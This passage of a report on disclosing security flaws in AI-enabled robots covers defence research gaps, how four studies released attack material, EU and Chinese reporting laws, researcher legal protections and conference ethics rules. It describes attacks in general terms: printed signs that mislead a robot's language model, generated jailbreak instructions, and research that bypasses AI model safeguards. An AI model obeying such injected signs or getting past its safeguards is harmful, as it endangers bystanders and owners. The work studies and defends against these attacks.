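| Commands the model passes to the robot | 29 | 46 |
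| Control of the movement itself | 5 | 18 |

Three quarters of the defences cover the commands that the model passes to the robot. Checking these commands is sensible when nobody can make the model fully reliable, because the check can stop a dangerous movement whatever caused it. It also suits a maker that rents its model. But the check relies on the robot's picture of the world, so a dangerous movement may look safe if an attacker has falsified that picture. Strict checks can also stop the robot too often. Alexander Robey, who led the 2024 study, says in GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* that shutting down at preset limits was enough when engineers could foresee most risks, but robots with AI need several layers of protection.

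For middleware and networks, there are only two defences to six attacks. One defence checks the form of commands, and the other looks for tampering with network traffic. These numbers are so small that one more defence paper would raise the ratio from one third to one half. They also leave out most ordinary network security, which protects robots even when no robotics paper covers it. However, two of the six attacks targeted ROS 2 systems with their security features switched on.

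The imbalance extends beyond robots. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, after removing duplicates, among the studies cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy. That is a ratio of 1.24 to 1. In a further group of surveys, the average attack-to-defence ratio was 2.15 to 1.

The ratio depends heavily on which reviews are included. Together, the 16 reviews cite 787 attack papers and 563 defence papers, including duplicates, a ratio of 1.4 to 1. This falls to 1.1 without one review of attacks that need no inside knowledge of a model, and rises to 1.9 without one review of mathematically guaranteed defences. Zhang's count and the robot survey were also compiled differently, so the difference between their ratios means little.

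Neither count measures risk. Attack papers are easier to publish because they need to show only one failure, perhaps under favourable conditions, while reviewers expect a defence to survive many attacks without making the system less useful. Companies may also keep their best defences private. Liu and colleagues warn that the popular topics are partly those that researchers can easily measure, and that a neglected part of the robot may be just as dangerous. For example, a single paper on an attack that needs only a printed sign could matter more than twenty on attacks that need a laboratory.

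Zhang considers the objection that a young field needs to find its problems before it can solve them. This is plausible for robots, since 30 of the 58 attack records date from 2026. He finds it less convincing for subjects researchers have studied for years, where another attack may add less than a better defence. For the researcher with the misleading sign, the totals matter less than whether a defence against that attack exists and whether the robot's maker can install it.

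### What four studies released

Researchers have no agreed practice for handling such weaknesses, so they have made very different choices. The table compares four of the studies above, based on their ethics and disclosure statements.

| Study | Notice to companies | Released | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Kang and colleagues | 45 days for the affected model vendors | The program that generates attacks | The dataset of harmful instructions, except from accredited researchers |
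| Dorzhiev | None mentioned | All code, data and results | Nothing |
| Rashid and Dasu | OpenAI and Google, with about 90 days proposed | A full description of the method | Working attack code, with no end date |
| Zendel and colleagues | 90 days for all providers, longer where a fix is under way | The defence in full, and one example of each kind of attack | The full attack set until the embargo ends, then available on request |

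Li, Kang and colleagues limited access to their existing harmful instructions, but this protects little because anyone with their program can generate new ones. They also notified the companies behind the models, but their statement does not mention robot makers, who could have added checks on movement. Their own tests showed that such checks were needed, since attacks still succeeded 52% and 65% of the time against two existing defences.

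Several facts help justify Dorzhiev's full release. He worked entirely in simulation, the filter he defeated was his own, and the network problem has a known remedy. Other researchers can also use his data to test new defences. Still, the models he tested are real products, and the paper includes the disguised instructions that worked. Writing to the models' developers before publishing would have taken him very little effort.

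Rashid and Dasu will keep withholding their working code regardless of the embargo, because they say releasing it would make misuse easier before defences are widespread. They also say that qualified researchers can rebuild the attack from the paper, which is hard to reconcile with their description of the paper as non-operational. Leaving out the code still prevents immediate copying, but a decision to withhold something indefinitely should include a condition for reconsidering it, such as evidence that the main developers have retrained their models.

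Zendel and colleagues sent the defence to companies with the first notice and printed it in full in the paper, "so defenders need not wait". This was the most useful order, since a small company could add the defence the same day. A capable attacker could imitate the examples in the paper, so the embargo on the rest gives limited protection, but it doesn't delay the defence.

Conference ethics rules increasingly shape these decisions, but all four statements describe what the researchers intended to do and don't show whether the companies used the time. Li, Kang and colleagues were still waiting for vendors to respond when they wrote their paper, and so were Rashid and Dasu.

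### Is an embargo useful when nobody expects a fix?

If no repair is coming, a 90-day embargo at best postpones the danger by 90 days. For a robot with five years of use left, that is about 5% of its remaining life. Rashid and Dasu decided to publish for a related reason. They argued that silence would not remove the weakness, which already existed in products, and would delay work on defences.

A short embargo can still be worthwhile if the companies can reduce the risk in other ways. In a month, the inspection robot's maker might be able to prevent signs from overriding the owner's instructions, lower the robot's speed near people, or prepare advice for owners. The researcher can ask at the start what the company intends to do and how long it will take, and extend the embargo only while that work continues. If the company has no plan, waiting just delays telling owners, who may be able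 to protect people themselves by keeping the robot out of public areas or having someone supervise it.

She could then release the defence and a way of testing for the weakness before releasing any harmful examples. The test need not contain a dangerous instruction. A maker can check whether a robot obeys unauthorised signs by using one that tells it to turn round in an empty room. A company that rents its model from a supplier can run the same test on several models before choosing one, and again after each update.

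A harmless test still reveals the type of attack, and someone could replace the harmless instruction with a dangerous one. When a weakness is this easy to exploit, the test may be operational detail, in which case the researcher should give it privately to manufacturers first. Publishing the test is safer when turning it into an attack would take much more work, such as finding a wording that gets past the model's safety training.

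Publishing a defence early also carries a risk, because attackers can study it. Zendel and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knew their added instruction could fabricate the independent support it requires, but they did not test that attack. A robot maker that trusted the 3.6% figure might remove other safeguards too soon. A defence published early should therefore be accompanied by a list of the attacks it has been tested against. Outside researchers will also need some of the withheld examples to try to break it, and restricted access can provide these without putting the whole collection online.

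## What do laws and conference rules require?

In most of the cases so far, manufacturers and researchers decided for themselves what to report and when. New laws now take some of those decisions away from manufacturers. For researchers, the law deals more with which robots they may test than with how much they may publish. Security conferences have also begun to set their own rules.

### Europe's duty to report attacks

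The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report any actively exploited vulnerability in a connected product. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. Manufacturers must also report severe security incidents, such as an intruder taking over the channel that delivers updates.

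The reporting duty began as planned on 11 September 2026, and NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* confirms the date. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, opened the reporting website the same day, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026).

| Report | Deadline | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware | The EU countries where it knows the product is available |
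| Full notification | 72 hours after it becomes aware | The product, the general nature of the flaw and the exploit, and what users can do |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or mitigation is available | Severity, impact, the fix, and anything known about the attacker |

The final report on a severe incident is due a month after the full notification. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* explains that a manufacturer counts as aware of an attack once it has made a prompt initial assessment and is reasonably certain the attack happened.

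Each report goes to ENISA and to a national incident response team, normally in the country where the company makes its cybersecurity decisions. A robot maker with no base in the EU reports in the country of its European representative or, failing that, of its importer, its distributor or most of its users. The national team forwards the report to its counterparts wherever the product is on sale. It can delay forwarding a report in exceptional circumstances, such as during a coordinated disclosure. Detailed rules for such delays followed in December 2025, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page.

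The public may learn little from all this. The manufacturer must tell affected users about the flaw and how to protect themselves, but the Act sets no deadline in hours. If the manufacturer is too slow, the national team may tell users itself. It may also inform the general public about a severe incident, but the Act has no matching provision for an exploited flaw. Once a fix exists, ENISA adds the flaw to a European database with the manufacturer's agreement. Bystanders are not users, so they might never hear of the flaw.

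This rule would not have required reports of most of the robot flaws described earlier, because a researcher's discovery does not count as an attack. Of the nine published cases, only the Ecovacs case involved publicly known intrusions by strangers. Unitree could have left the UniPwn flaws open for the same 129 days without having to report them. Manufacturers also can't report attacks they don't know about.

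### Which robots the Act covers

The Act applies to hardware and software whose normal use includes a data connection, so it covers robot vacuums, factory arms and four-legged inspection robots. It also covers the manufacturer's cloud service if the robot needs that service for one of its functions. The phone app can also count as part of the robot. The European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), a draft from March, gives the example of a fitness tracker that needs an app to show its measurements. The Act would therefore cover most of the cloud and app flaws in the earlier cases.

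The Act does not cover several kinds of machine because other laws apply to them, including cars, marine equipment, certified aircraft and drones, and medical devices such as surgical robots. It also excludes products developed or modified exclusively for defence or national security. That exclusion might apply to a version of Ghost Robotics' Vision 60 adapted for one army, but not to a standard model that police forces can also buy. According to IBF Solutions, a consultancy on product rules, the Act also does not cover machines a company builds only for its own use, so a warehouse operator that makes its own robots would not have to file reports.

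The Act's reporting duty covers robots already in use, but its other duties apply to them only if someone substantially modifies them after 11 December 2027. Without such a modification, a manufacturer may have to report that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a robot it sold in 2025 but have no duty under the Act to repair it. The date applies to each unit rather than to the model, so if one robot is sold in November 2027 and an identical one in January 2028, only the second comes with a right to updates.

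### What manufacturers must do from December 2027

From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must have a coordinated disclosure policy and a contact address for vulnerability reports. They must also fix flaws without delay and normally provide free security updates. Hypershell, which answered that it was not pursuing vulnerability reports, would then have to change that position to sell new exoskeletons in the EU, unless they counted as medical devices.

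The EU Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to provide security support for as long as they expect a product to be in use, and for at least five years unless its expected life is shorter. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the European Commission's final guidance, stresses that the support period must reflect users' expectations and the product's purpose. A factory arm that normally works for 12 years should therefore get about 12 years of support. If manufacturers treat the five-year minimum as the norm, many industrial robots will still be in use after their updates stop.

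Once an update is available, the manufacturer must publish a description of the flaw, the affected products, the severity, the consequences and the remedy. This is level 3 on the scale of detail, an ordinary advisory. The Act does not require manufacturers to publish a proof of concept. It also lets them delay the advisory until users have had a chance to install the fix, if publishing sooner would do more harm than good.

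A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a bought-in part must tell the supplier and share any fix it has developed. This should only partly solve the problem of vulnerable robot models that aren't listed in any advisory, because other robot makers using the same part still depend on the supplier to tell them.

The Act also bans the sale of products with known exploitable vulnerabilities, which could be a problem for robots with AI models that nobody can fully repair. It defines a vulnerability as any "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, which seems to cover the inspection robot's tendency to obey misleading signs. According to Orrick, a manufacturer that cannot adequately address a risk may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. The robot's maker might have to sell it only for use on fenced sites, or prevent signs from overriding the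 owner's instructions.

Enforcement will probably be weak at first. Only the reporting article and the chapter on testing bodies took effect early, so the provisions on fines don't apply until December 2027. Even then, authorities cannot fine small companies for missing the 24-hour deadline, and they cannot fine organisations that maintain open-source software, which the Act calls open-source software stewards, for any violation. Open Robotics is probably a steward. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) lists stewards beside manufacturers under the reporting duty that began in September, but Help Net Security reports that the duty starts for stewards in December 2027, which fits the Act's timetable better.

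Robot makers will also have to follow the EU's new Machinery Regulation, most of which applies from 20 January 2027, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. It covers physical safety, including the risks of autonomous mobile machines, and complying with one law does not exempt a manufacturer from the other. Britain has had a narrower rule for consumer products since April 2024. It requires manufacturers to tell the public how to report a security problem and how long updates will continue, and bars them from shipping every unit with the same default password.

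### China's 2021 rules

China's Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities took effect on 1 September 2021. A company that provides a network product in China must report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. This duty is much broader than the European one because it applies whether or not anyone has exploited the flaw.

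The rules also restrict what researchers in China may do with a flaw:

- They may not publish it before the manufacturer has a fix. If they think earlier publication is necessary, they must assess it jointly with the manufacturer and report to the industry and public security ministries, which evaluate the case first.
- They may not publish or supply programs designed for exploiting flaws to endanger networks.
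- They may not give unpublished flaws to organisations or people abroad, other than the product's provider.

These restrictions apply to activity in China, so they cover Unitree but not a researcher in Europe who studies one of its robots. If the company follows the rules, her private report reaches the ministry within two days, while everyone else may wait 90 days or more to learn of the flaw. She usually has to accept this, because Unitree cannot repair the flaw without the details. But it weakens the assumption that only she and Unitree know about the flaw during the embargo, which is a reason to give owners a safe mitigation early.

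A researcher in China who finds a flaw in the same robot can tell Unitree, but if it doesn't respond, she cannot ask CERT/CC for help or privately warn a foreign police force that uses the robot, as Makris tried to do in Nottinghamshire. The ban on publishing before a fix has no expiry date, so she cannot credibly set a 90-day deadline on her own.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write that robot and device makers in East Asia often ignore or decline reports from foreign researchers, sometimes citing internal policies or regulatory constraints. The 2021 rules are a poor excuse for refusing reports, since they require manufacturers to keep a channel for receiving them and encourage rewards for reporting. A manufacturer could still worry that discussing an unpublished flaw with a foreigner counts as sending it abroad, which might explain some of the silence. But Unitree corresponded with Laflamme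 at length, so a Chinese company can hold such a conversation.

Under the Chinese rules, the ministry passes flaw reports to the national computer emergency team and to a notification centre linked to the police. The rules give intelligence agencies no role. But in a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced sharing arrangements through which flaw reports could also reach the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. In 2022, Microsoft had suggested that the rules probably contributed to Chinese state hackers' increased use of previously unknown flaws.

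Cary and Del Rosso's evidence concerns who can see the reports, which is easier to establish than what anyone did with them. Microsoft's suggestion rests largely on timing, and a state with skilled hackers could have found more flaws even without the rules. Neither claim is about robots. A researcher can plan without knowing whether the reports were misused, because the rules explicitly require the two-day report and any government that receives an unfixed flaw could misuse it. Dozens of security experts made that objection to the draft European Act in 2023. The European duty carries less of this risk because it applies only when at least one attacker already has the flaw.

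### What protects a researcher

The researcher studying the inspection robot may have to break a software lock to examine its firmware. American copyright law normally forbids this, but an exemption renewed in October 2024 for three years allows it for good-faith security research if she lawfully acquired the device or has the owner's permission. She must work in a setting designed to avoid harm to people and use what she learns mainly to make such devices safer.

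The exemption lets a researcher break the lock but not distribute a tool for breaking it. An American who released something like Makris's tool for altering Unitree firmware would not be covered. In the same review, officials declined to add an exemption for testing AI models for bias and similar faults because they found that the researchers' difficulties came mostly from other causes, such as companies closing their accounts. A researcher who probes a robot's rented AI model may therefore lose access to it even if she breaks no law.

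Intruding into someone else's computer is a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Act for good-faith security research. The policy does not bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing, and a later administration can withdraw it.

Europe has no common legal protection for security testing. Belgium has allowed people to look for flaws without prior consent since 2023, and Portugal adopted a similar exemption in December 2025, both under strict conditions. In Germany, a 2024 draft reform lapsed when the government fell. Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 has no public-interest defence for researchers, but in December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was working on one.

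| Measure | What it protects | What it leaves unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| US copyright exemption | Breaking software locks on a robot the researcher owns or has permission to test | The maker's cloud, strangers' robots, and distributing the tools |
| US prosecution policy | Good-faith research, against federal charges | Private lawsuits and state charges |
| Belgian law | Proportionate testing, reported promptly to the organisation and the authorities | Publishing without the national cybersecurity centre's consent |
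| Portuguese law | Limited testing, reported at once | Disruptive tests, deceiving staff, and keeping data |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting a flaw to the authorities | The testing that uncovered it |

The protection in the last row is limited. A voluntary report cannot impose extra obligations on the person who makes it or, by itself, increase her liability, but the police may still investigate how she found the flaw. These provisions take effect only in December 2027, and Help Net Security reports that ENISA's website will accept voluntary reports in a later phase.

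These protections have gaps for robot research because many robot flaws involve a shared cloud. A researcher who buys a vacuum may examine it freely, but the server it connects to belongs to the manufacturer, and the other vacuums on that server belong to strangers. Sammy Azdoufal accidentally gained access to DJI vacuums in homes in about 24 countries, and a Portuguese exemption would not settle whether that access was legal in the others. The American prosecution policy might help someone who stopped and reported the problem immediately, but probably not someone who drove a stranger's vacuum around to demonstrate the flaw.

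The safest course is to use two robots she owns, with separate accounts, and show that one can reach the other. Even this sends unexpected commands to the manufacturer's servers, so she needs the company's permission, either in a published policy or in writing. Volkswagen obtained its injunction through a claim over confidential information, and none of the measures in the table would defeat such a claim.

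### What security conferences ask

Many researchers publish at academic conferences, which can reject a paper even if the work was lawful. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito compared the 2026 ethics rules of six leading security conferences.

| Conference | Always required | Required in some cases, or encouraged |
|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Ethics section, analysis of who is affected, weighing of benefits and harms, mitigations | Discussion of misuse, ethics-board review, coordinated disclosure |
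| IEEE S&P | Ethics section | Weighing of benefits and harms, mitigations, ethics-board review, coordinated disclosure |
| NDSS | Weighing of benefits and harms | Ethics section, mitigations, ethics-board review, coordinated disclosure |
| ACM CCS | None | All seven items listed for USENIX Security |
| IEEE EuroS&P | Weighing of benefits and harms | None |
| ACM AsiaCCS | None | None |

All six conferences reserve the right to reject a paper on ethical grounds, but EuroS&P and AsiaCCS give authors only a sentence or two of guidance. USENIX Security, the strictest, requires authors to explain why they decided to go ahead and to list any harm they have not mitigated.

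Four of the six conferences would require a paper on the inspection robot's missing identity check to address coordinated disclosure. None of the seven items concerns how much operational detail the paper may contain. The researchers could notify the manufacturer, describe the danger to bystanders and then print the commands without breaking the rules, provided that the reviewers accepted their reasons.

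### Recognising misuse and preventing it

Happe and Cito studied how researchers handle these questions in 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 about AI agents that attack computer systems on their own. Happe scored each paper on 11 points, such as whether it discussed misuse and whether it gave defenders advice. Two AI models repeated the scoring as a check, and both researchers reviewed every disagreement.

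| What the paper reported | Papers | Share of 54 |
|---|---|---|
| Measures to keep the experiment itself safe | 49 | 91% |
| Recognition that others could misuse the work | 31 | 57% |
| A concrete mitigation against misuse | 8 | 15% |
| Code released publicly | 21 | 39% |
| Attack prompts printed, but no code released | 6 | 11% |
| Code withheld or restricted for security reasons | 4 | 7% |

Almost all the researchers contained their agents in the laboratory, but very few took precautions against misuse by people who might download them. In nine papers, researchers bypassed an AI model's safeguards, and none of these papers mentioned telling the model's provider. Happe and Cito think researchers have come to see such bypasses as a normal step in the work rather than a finding to report.

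The 15% depends on a strict definition of mitigation, which includes restricting access, disclosing a flaw to the product's maker and giving advice specific to AI attackers, but not general advice such as hardening a system. Including general advice raises the share to 33%. In another 23 papers, the researchers didn't say whether their code was available, and some may have held it back out of caution. Happe and Cito found no countermeasure in 16 of the 54 papers even under the most generous assumptions they could think of.

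Of the 27 papers that released code or prompts, 70% discussed misuse, compared with 44% of the 27 that released neither. Researchers who publish a tool may feel more need to justify it. Some of the others may not have got round to releasing anything, so not releasing an exploit is not in itself a sign of care.

Most of the papers predate the 2026 rules, so the audit is not a test of whether the rules work. Only 20 of the 54 papers had the separate ethics section that USENIX Security and IEEE S&P now require, so the other 34 would have to add one to comply. Happe and Cito doubt that the rules will close the gap between recognising misuse and preventing it, because authors can meet most of them by writing a discussion. They want conferences to ask authors directly about the conditions of release and about help for defenders.

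These 54 papers are an imperfect comparison for robot papers because their agents mostly used known attacks on ordinary networks. Only one paper reported new vulnerabilities, which its authors disclosed to the makers. A robot paper is more likely to reveal a new flaw in a named product, so coordinated disclosure matters more for robot research.

Robot researchers can also publish where security reviewers may never see the work. The two largest robotics conferences, ICRA and IROS, follow the general publishing rules of IEEE, the engineering association. Those rules require authors to state whether a review board approved research on people or animals, but not whether the manufacturer knows about a flaw. IEEE S&P, one of the association's security conferences, does address disclosure, so a robotics conference could add the question to its own call for papers. Currently, the researcher could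 submit the same account of the inspection robot to either kind of conference, but probably only reviewers at the security conference would ask what the robot's maker knew.

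## When is it defensible to withhold operational detail?

The researcher who studied the inspection robot may still have to decide whether to publish the commands that move it, even after following every law and conference rule. Security researchers give conflicting advice, partly because they want different things from disclosure. Someone who mainly wants owners to know about a flaw can publish much less than someone who wants to teach others how to find new ones.

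### Full disclosure and the right to know

Schneier argued in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007) that keeping flaws secret makes sense only if hackers can't find them on their own and companies will spend money fixing flaws the public never hears about. He rejected both assumptions and concluded that public scrutiny is the only reliable way to improve security. The robot cases give some support to his view of the second assumption, since SharkNinja and Unitree both acted faster once their flaws were in the news.

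Owners may also have a right to know, even if publication changes nothing else. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023) tests this argument with an invented case. Researchers find a flaw in a wireless medical implant whose manufacturer has gone out of business. Nobody can update the implant, nobody will ever attack it, and other engineers would learn nothing from the flaw. The researchers must tell everyone or no one, because a secret shared with all the relevant doctors would leak. Patients cannot make an informed choice unless the researchers tell them, but some who are told will live in fear or refuse a device that would have added ten years to their lives. The case is designed so that judging by consequences gives a different answer from judging by rights.

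Patients have a right to know that their implant is flawed and what could happen, but even they don't need the radio commands that exploit the flaw. Their right to know therefore strongly supports publishing an advisory but gives little reason to publish an exploit. CERT/CC refused to publish exploits in 2000, reasoning that far fewer people benefit from them than suffer from their misuse.

Supporters of full disclosure can reply that some defenders need the exploit. Google Project Zero believes that a proof of concept helps network administrators decide which patches to install first, and lets security experts test a fix or detect an attack. This is a good reason to give the exploit to those defenders. Whether to publish it depends on how hard they are to reach privately.

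### Firm deadlines and open-ended ones

Coordinated disclosure with a firm deadline gives the public the details even if the manufacturer has done nothing. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) describes both private reporting and later publication as widely accepted best practice. Google Project Zero provides the best evidence for the deadline. By July 2025, it had reported 2,131 flaws under a 90-day deadline, and vendors had fixed 95.5% of them in time. One vendor responded 40% faster than before.

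The team published the other 95 flaws while users had no patch, which might have helped attackers. Google Project Zero argues that it hardly did, because anyone able to turn one of its reports into a complete attack could have found another flaw, and a patch usually follows soon after the deadline.

That reply is persuasive for browsers and phones, but much less so for robots. Only about half of the robot flaws in the Robotic Hacking Community's database have a confirmed fix, so a deadline would expose many unrepaired products. If a robot lacks an identity check, an attacker also may not have to build anything more. A robotics researcher can still set a firm deadline for publishing the warning, but the deadline passing is a poor reason to release the commands.

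OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, by contrast, leaves timelines open-ended by default, and the company's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* usually requires the vendor or maintainer to consent before publication. The best argument for this approach is that AI now finds flaws faster than people can repair them, as the backlog of Anthropic's reports shows. A strict deadline would make many flaws public before anyone had fixed them.

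But a consent rule works badly with a manufacturer like Hypershell, which refuses to discuss reports. Long silence can also lead to worse disclosures. CERT/CC has found that when no responsible channel exists, people who discover flaws often feel they must go public to force the vendor to act, and these disclosures often include working exploits.

### The user-centred view

In his doctoral thesis, *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) judges disclosure policies by whose interests they serve. He calls Alias Robotics' 90-day deadline user-centred and Open Robotics' 2020 policy, which has no deadline, vendor-centred. He argues that vendor-centred policies leave users exposed for longer. He also argues that under such policies researchers are expected to hand over valuable work without pay or proper credit, sometimes under legal threat, so fewer people look for flaws. He wants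 technical details published after a patch because other defenders can learn from them.

He founded Alias Robotics, so he is not a neutral judge of its policy. His own data also fit poorly with that policy. About four in five of the flaws he counted in robots from Universal Robots and MiR were unpublished. He treats this as a sign of how unprepared those manufacturers were, but whoever held the flaws had also chosen to keep them private. They may have done so for users' sake, fearing that publication would hurt owners who had no fix.

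Users and researchers don't always want the same thing. The owner of a robot that cannot be updated benefits from a warning but gains nothing from a tutorial on attacking it. Mayoral-Vilches could answer that robotics has too few trained defenders. In his 2019 survey of 52 people who work with ROS, 73% thought they had invested too little in protecting their robots, and only 26% said their organisations had invested. He wrote a manual with step-by-step tutorials to help fill the gap. Training needs worked examples, but they can come from flaws that manufacturers have repaired or from robots no longer in use.

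### Lasting secrecy

Publishing some knowledge is never justified, because no defence against its misuse is good enough. Shevlane and Dafoe give the examples of making a virus for which no vaccine exists and of enriching uranium in the 1960s. A centrifuge blueprint helps a country build a bomb without helping its neighbours protect themselves against one. Publishing a key shared by robots that nobody can update is similar on a smaller scale, because it helps attackers but gives owners no way to protect their robots.

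The usual objection to withholding detail is that others will rebuild whatever the researcher leaves out. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt OpenAI's GPT-2 to show that partial publication was futile. Their work showed that capable people could rebuild the model, but many people who might misuse it could not have. The objection is stronger for a simple robot flaw, which an AI agent can find in hours.

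Secrecy about a robot flaw, unlike secrecy about a virus, also has a natural end point. Once owners have scrapped the last affected robot, the method is harmless unless newer models share the flaw. Permanent secrecy is therefore hard to justify, but keeping the method secret for ten years may be reasonable.

### Six conditions for withholding detail

Much of this disagreement disappears when we separate warning people about a flaw from explaining how to exploit it. The arguments about owners' rights and careless manufacturers mainly support an early, specific warning, while the arguments for secrecy mainly concern the operational detail. The conditions below apply only to withholding that detail.

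Withholding operational detail is worthwhile if it prevents more attacks than it causes by hampering defenders. That depends on what defenders need, what attackers already know, and how much harm is at stake. Conditions covering access, time limits and checking are also needed, because the person who decides may be wrong or may benefit from the secrecy.

| Condition | Argument for it | What defeats it |
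|---|---|---|
| Defenders still get what they need to act | Owners have a right to protect themselves | A defence that nobody can build or test without the detail |
| Attackers are unlikely to have the detail or find it soon | Secrecy is useless against people who already know | A method already in wide use |
| The harm is severe and the exposure long | A published method stays useful for as long as robots are vulnerable | A fix that has reached nearly every robot |
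| People who need the detail can obtain it | Outsiders build defences and test repairs | A gatekeeper who ignores requests, or a group so large that it leaks |
| The withholding has a stated reason and an end date or event | Open-ended silence protects careless manufacturers | An event that may never happen, or a date that nobody enforces |
| Others can check the claim | False alarms harm owners and manufacturers | A checker with a stake in the result |

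The researcher can test whether defenders have enough information by asking what each of them would do differently with the exploit. Owners don't need it to install an update or switch off a radio, but they do need it if they can repair a locked robot only by breaking into it.

The condition about attackers should depend less on whether one attacker could find the flaw than on how many more people could carry out the attack if the detail were public. Some attacker could find almost any simple robot flaw within weeks, so a strict reading would almost never allow withholding detail about such flaws. The same distinction applies once attacks have begun. Google Project Zero and Anthropic then both shorten their usual deadline to seven days, which is sensible for a warning. Withholding the exploit may still be defensible, because most people who would misuse it may not know it yet.

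When robots stay vulnerable for a long time, a published exploit can do more damage, but others also have more time to find a withheld flaw on their own. If attackers take a year on average to find a flaw, and are equally likely to find it on any day, the chance that it stays secret through a robot's remaining five years of service is below 1% (e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.007). If they take 6.9 years on average, as in the RAND records, the chance is about 48%.

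Coordinators disagree about who should have early access. CERT/CC generally shares a report with anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution, and with critical infrastructure sites it believes are at risk. Google Project Zero refuses requests for early access by default because it has seen sharing under embargo lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. For a robot, a reasonable compromise is to give the exploit to the few people who will build or test a defence, and a plain warning to everyone else.

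Withholding detail until a particular event can leave it withheld indefinitely if the event depends on an unwilling manufacturer. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' promise to wait for patches has this problem in Hypershell's case. It is safer to set both an event and a date, and to act on whichever comes first. The researcher should then either publish the detail or give a public reason for holding it longer, preferably one that someone independent has accepted.

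Some conditions matter more than others. If the harm is severe enough, withholding detail can be defensible even when attackers may find the flaw fairly soon. But severity never excuses leaving owners unable to protect themselves or making an alarming claim that nobody can check.

### How to release part of a finding

The quickest option is to announce that a flaw exists, which Google Project Zero does within about a week of reporting one to the vendor. Willis hopes that these notices will prompt companies that build on a supplier's product to ask about the fix. He concedes that they also draw unwelcome attention to vendors whose products no other company builds on.

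Announcing a flaw without giving details helps attackers little when the product is as large as Apple's macOS, which everyone assumes has flaws. It helps them more when the product is a small robot with one radio and a few functions, because there are fewer places to look. The announcement doesn't help owners until it includes something they can do, so a robotics researcher should add a mitigation as soon as she has tested one.

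She can also release a detection rule, which lets monitoring software recognise an attack. A rule that matches the exact malicious message would reveal that message, so it is better to detect the circumstances of an attack, such as a movement command from a device the owner has not approved. Attackers can use detectors too. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a system for generating fake news whose output became harder to detect after its makers filtered it through their own detector. A detection rule on a company's network also will not detect an attacker who contacts the robot directly by radio.

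Delaying publication of an exploit gives owners time to install a fix. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* generally allows 30 days between the patch and full technical details, and longer when installation is unusually complex or the flaw affects unusually many users. Robots may need the longer period. If half of the remaining owners install a fix every 90 days, as in the device-days example, 79% of the robots are still vulnerable after 30 days and 10% after about 300. A delay achieves less when attackers can read the patch. Google Project Zero treats a public source-code change that fixes a flaw as equivalent to disclosure, even if it isn't labelled as a security fix.

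### Who decides on restricted access?

Restricted access means giving withheld material only to vetted people on request. The makers of the fake-news generator gave its largest version only to researchers who emailed them, then released it to everyone several months later. This arrangement was simple and temporary, but it let the makers decide who could examine their own work. A robotics researcher in that position could refuse a critic or approve a stranger who wrote a convincing letter.

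Letting a company control access has its own problems. Anthropic chose which partners could use its Mythos model to look for flaws, and some observers suspected that the caution was partly marketing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. At first the partners apparently could not publish what they found. Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos* reports that, according to Anthropic, the partners had asked for confidentiality, and the company later relaxed the terms so that important information could reach more defenders. That explanation may well be true, but outsiders had no say in either decision.

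A robot manufacturer has an even clearer conflict of interest, because it could veto an unflattering test. A national coordinator is usually the better choice, if it has the staff. VicOne, which assigns CVE identifiers for robots, excludes end-of-life products, so the owner of an abandoned robot could not rely on it.

Whoever decides on requests for withheld detail should publish the criteria, answer within a set time and record each approval and refusal. Applicants should have to show what they will build or test and which machine they will use. Affiliation with a famous university is weak evidence of either. Someone other than the decision-maker should hear appeals, because otherwise a refusal can prevent the check that would expose a weak claim.

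### Do withheld details hide weak findings?

In 2006, David Maynor and Jon Ellch told the Black Hat security conference that they could take over an Apple laptop in less than a minute. They showed a video instead of a live attack and said they had used a third-party wireless card. The audience could not tell from the video alone how far the result applied to an ordinary Apple laptop. Schneier on Security's *Faux Disclosure* (2006) recommended an essay that gave the name "faux disclosure" to this practice of disclosing a flaw without really disclosing it.

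The same suspicion is reasonable when a robotics paper describes a spectacular attack and leaves out the steps. The attack may have worked only once in 20 attempts, or needed a setting no customer uses. A researcher can answer many such doubts without helping attackers. She can publish the robot's model and firmware version, the distance, the number of attempts and successes, any settings she changed, and which steps she only inferred from the code. She can also report failed attempts, which help owners understand the limits of the danger.

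Readers still have to trust that she reported all this honestly, so someone else should repeat the attack. Anthropic has six outside security firms try to reproduce flaws that its models find. By early November 2026, the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2%. Anthropic, which pays the firms, acknowledges that they sometimes make mistakes. It considers the number of patches a more reliable measure, because a maintainer who repairs a flaw has presumably accepted that it is real. Researchers can't use that measure when a robot maker refuses to answer.

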